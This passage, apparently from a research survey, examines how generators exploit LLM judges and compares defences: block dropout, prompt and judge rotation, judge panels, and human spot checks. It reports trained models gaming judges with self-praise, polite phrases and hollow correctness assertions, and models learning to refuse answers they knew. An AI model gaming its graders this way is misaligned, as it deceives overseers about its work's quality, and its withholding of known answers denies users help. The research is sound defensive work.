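Independent dropout works poorly when several criteria reward the same thing. One medical rubric had three criteria about a childhood elbow injury becoming rare after age five. If each criterion drops out with probability f, all r copies of a requirement disappear together with probability f^r. With three copies and a 50% dropout rate, all three disappear one time in eight. The rest of the time, at least one copy still rewards the same behavior.

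Block dropout drops all the copies together with probability f, or half the time in this example. Yang and colleagues formed the blocks before training by grouping criteria with similar embeddings. Across two subjects and three model sizes, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout on the gold judge's scale. The largest gain depends on which runs are compared, because independent dropout did better in the earlier pair of runs with that model.

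Criteria with different wording can also reward the same trick. A judge might mark both "uses clear language" and "covers the main risks" as met because an answer has neat headings. Blocks built from the criteria's text would separate these two, whereas blocks built from the judge's verdicts could group them together, though Yang and colleagues tried verdict-based blocks only on saved answers, not in training.

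No form of dropout helps much if one trick satisfies the whole rubric. If the judge accepts an answer's unsupported claim to meet every criterion, as it did in *OPD Before RL*, the answer gets full marks whichever criteria are masked.

If a program uses dropout with an archive, it needs to score a new story and the stored one with the same mask whenever they compete for a place. Otherwise, a worse story scored under an easy mask could replace a stored story scored under a harsh one. The answer in the example above scores 0.6 on the full rubric but 0.2 with one criterion removed.

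### Rewording the judge's prompt

Designers can also change the judge's instructions for applying its criteria. Wahi spent six rounds trying to improve a code-quality judge this way. The judge rated 54 collections of code from 1 to 5, and the table shows how often its rating matched the reference exactly and how far it was off on average.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
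|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for interfaces that never close their subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

None of the four changes to the rubric's content raised the number of exact matches above the original rubric's. The gain came from changing the order of the output, as described earlier. Wahi's explanation is that a model can ignore advice, but a required order prevents it from choosing a score before writing its reasons.

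The test used only 54 collections of code, so each one accounted for 1.9 percentage points. The first five rounds had 23 to 25 exact matches and the sixth had 28, which is five more than the fifth round but only three more than the original prompt. A model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. The final prompt matched 80% of the ratings in the small set used for tuning, compared with 51.9% overall, so the tuning had overfitted.

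Wahi used one prompt at a time, whereas prompt rotation switches between several during a run. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that draws the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a model in training cannot adapt to a single wording. However, the library's judge is meant mainly for evaluation after training, because calling it for every answer during training would be slow. The evidence listed for the library consists of checks that its training methods run and a study of searching legal contracts. Neither tests whether rotation reduces exploitation.

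Rotation should help with errors that depend on the wording or layout of the prompt, because a trick that works with only one version of the prompt would fail when the prompt changes. These errors can be large. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small models on legal compliance checklists and found that changing the order of the questions lowered a judge's agreement with the reference answers by up to 25 points. Rotation also makes score leakage less useful to the generator, since a higher score may come from an easier prompt rather than a better story.

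Rotating the prompt still sends every version to the same model. If that model overrates confident prose however the question is worded, rotation leaves the weakness in place. Wahi's attempts to reduce leniency by rewording the rubric suggest that such a weakness can be hard to remove.

An archive adds another problem, because a candidate needs to pass only once. Suppose a trick works on one of four prompts and the program draws a prompt at random for each submission. One candidate with the trick has a 25% chance of acceptance, but if the generator submits ten variants, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The accepted variant can then become a parent. To prevent this, the program would have to judge archived candidates again with other prompts and remove those that fail.

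### Rotating the judge model

Using a different judge model in each round can remove weaknesses specific to one model. The generator can still exploit a weakness that all the models share, because every judge rewards the same trick.

CHERRL, a training environment with known weaknesses, would be a good place to test rotation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a planted feature, such as self-praise. The researchers can therefore see when the total reward rises without the rubric score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight such settings, and it exploited the bonus in six. The table shows the training step at which exploitation began.

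| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction-following tasks | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| Warm or polite phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| A fixed three-part format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The model found self-praise late, apparently because self-praise rarely accompanied good answers at first. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise in a successful answer were a little over half the odds in an unsuccessful one, so learning to answer well made the model less likely to praise itself. Friendly phrases on health questions were about equally common in good and bad answers, and the model began exploiting them by step 68. A short trial could thus make a judge look safe when the model hasn't yet found the judge's weakness. The eventual damage can be serious. On a health benchmark, the model trained with the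 self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training.

Wang and colleagues did not test rotation, but they varied the size of a planted bonus for a trick from 0.3 to 1. The model discovered the trick earlier when the bonus was larger, but after that the size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast the trick spread. If one judge in three adds a full point for a trick and the program picks judges at random, the average bonus is a third of a point, so rotation might delay exploitation without preventing it. This is only suggestive, because the bonus in CHERRL was always available, and other judges in a rotation might penalize the trick instead of ignoring it.

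Designers could also wait for signs of exploitation before they change the judge. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the training logs, without access to the separate rubric scores, and estimates when exploitation began. Its best version detected all six cases, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. The agent only detects exploitation, and nobody changed the judge in response.

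No published experiment seems to have compared an open-ended search that changes the judge's prompt or model during the run with one that keeps the judge fixed. A fair test would give both searches the same number of candidates and have people rate outputs from early and late in each run.

### Panels of judges

A panel asks several judges about every candidate and combines their verdicts, so a trick has to work on enough of them at once. Dussert reports a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models from different families agreed with people better than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost.

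The benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then k judges provide about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, although independent judges would almost never have done so. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which were worth 3.51 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

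Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as k grows. With a correlation of 0.391, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

These correlations were measured on ordinary items, but a search looks for the exceptions. Suppose that in the worked example, four judges with independent random errors rate every candidate and the program averages their scores. The variance of the average error falls from 1 to 1/4. Without a trick, this raises the expected worth of the winner of a hundred candidates from 1.77 to 2.24. But if the trick fools all four judges, it still adds 6 points to the average, and the winner's expected worth rises only from 0.16 to 0.19. A candidate with the trick wins slightly more often (63% of the time instead of 59%), because fewer ordinary candidates beat it by luck. If the trick fools only one judge, it adds 1.5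 points to the average, and a candidate with it almost never wins.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel of judges during long training. Their generator solved school mathematics problems, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge answered "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. With a single judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

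The researchers then averaged the rewards from four models, one of which was the generator itself. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging logarithms gives one judge's firm rejection a lot of influence. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 100% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 32%. The generator still found arguments that most of the judges accepted, much as the image search by Nguyen and colleagues fooled three classifiers at once. All four judges were small models, so a stronger panel might have delayed the collapse.

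### Doubts that judges share

Judges can also share a tendency to reject good work. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. With a strict pass mark, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire.

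The training questions included only twelve former capitals that the model already answered correctly. One judge rejected eleven of these answers. On questions it had never trained on, a model trained with that judge then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance prevented the model from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had learned to withhold answers it still knew.

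A majority vote of five judges did not help. At the same strictness, the panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models trained with it lost 85% and 95% of the category. Yue and Vance also compared judges from four labs on PopQA, a set of factual questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals did not reveal the problem.

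This differs from judge exploitation because the judges underrated good answers instead of overrating bad ones, but a similar problem could arise in a search for stories. If every judge on a panel slightly underrates quiet domestic stories and the pass mark is high, a generator trained on the verdicts may stop writing them, and the archive's average rating would still look good.

Yue and Vance also found that some errors by a judge do little damage. When a judge wrongly accepted a particular answer, the model memorized it for that question and rarely made similar mistakes elsewhere. Preferences about form did spread. In all eight runs, a grader that rewarded long answers led the model to write longer answers to new questions. Panels and rotation therefore matter most for preferences that a generator can satisfy in any output, such as length or tone, but judges may share these preferences.

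### Bringing in outside evidence

Dussert proposes sending a case to a person whenever the scores from a panel of judges differ by more than a set amount, instead of averaging the scores, but leaves testing this to future work. In a search, this would catch tricks that fool only some of the judges. A trick that fools them all produces agreement, so people would also need to check a random sample of the candidates that every judge likes.

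Rentschler and Roberts had more success with a small amount of outside information than with extra judges. They showed the judge the correct answer for a random share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10%, and even 1% largely prevented the collapse. The generator could not tell which problems these were, so an empty argument always carried some risk.

Interestingness has no answer key, but people could rate a small random share of the candidates, and their ratings could replace the judge's for those candidates. Nobody seems to have tried this in an open-ended search. People might have to rate more than 1% of the candidates, since human ratings of stories vary far more than the answers to arithmetic problems. The designers would also need different people to serve as the gold judge.
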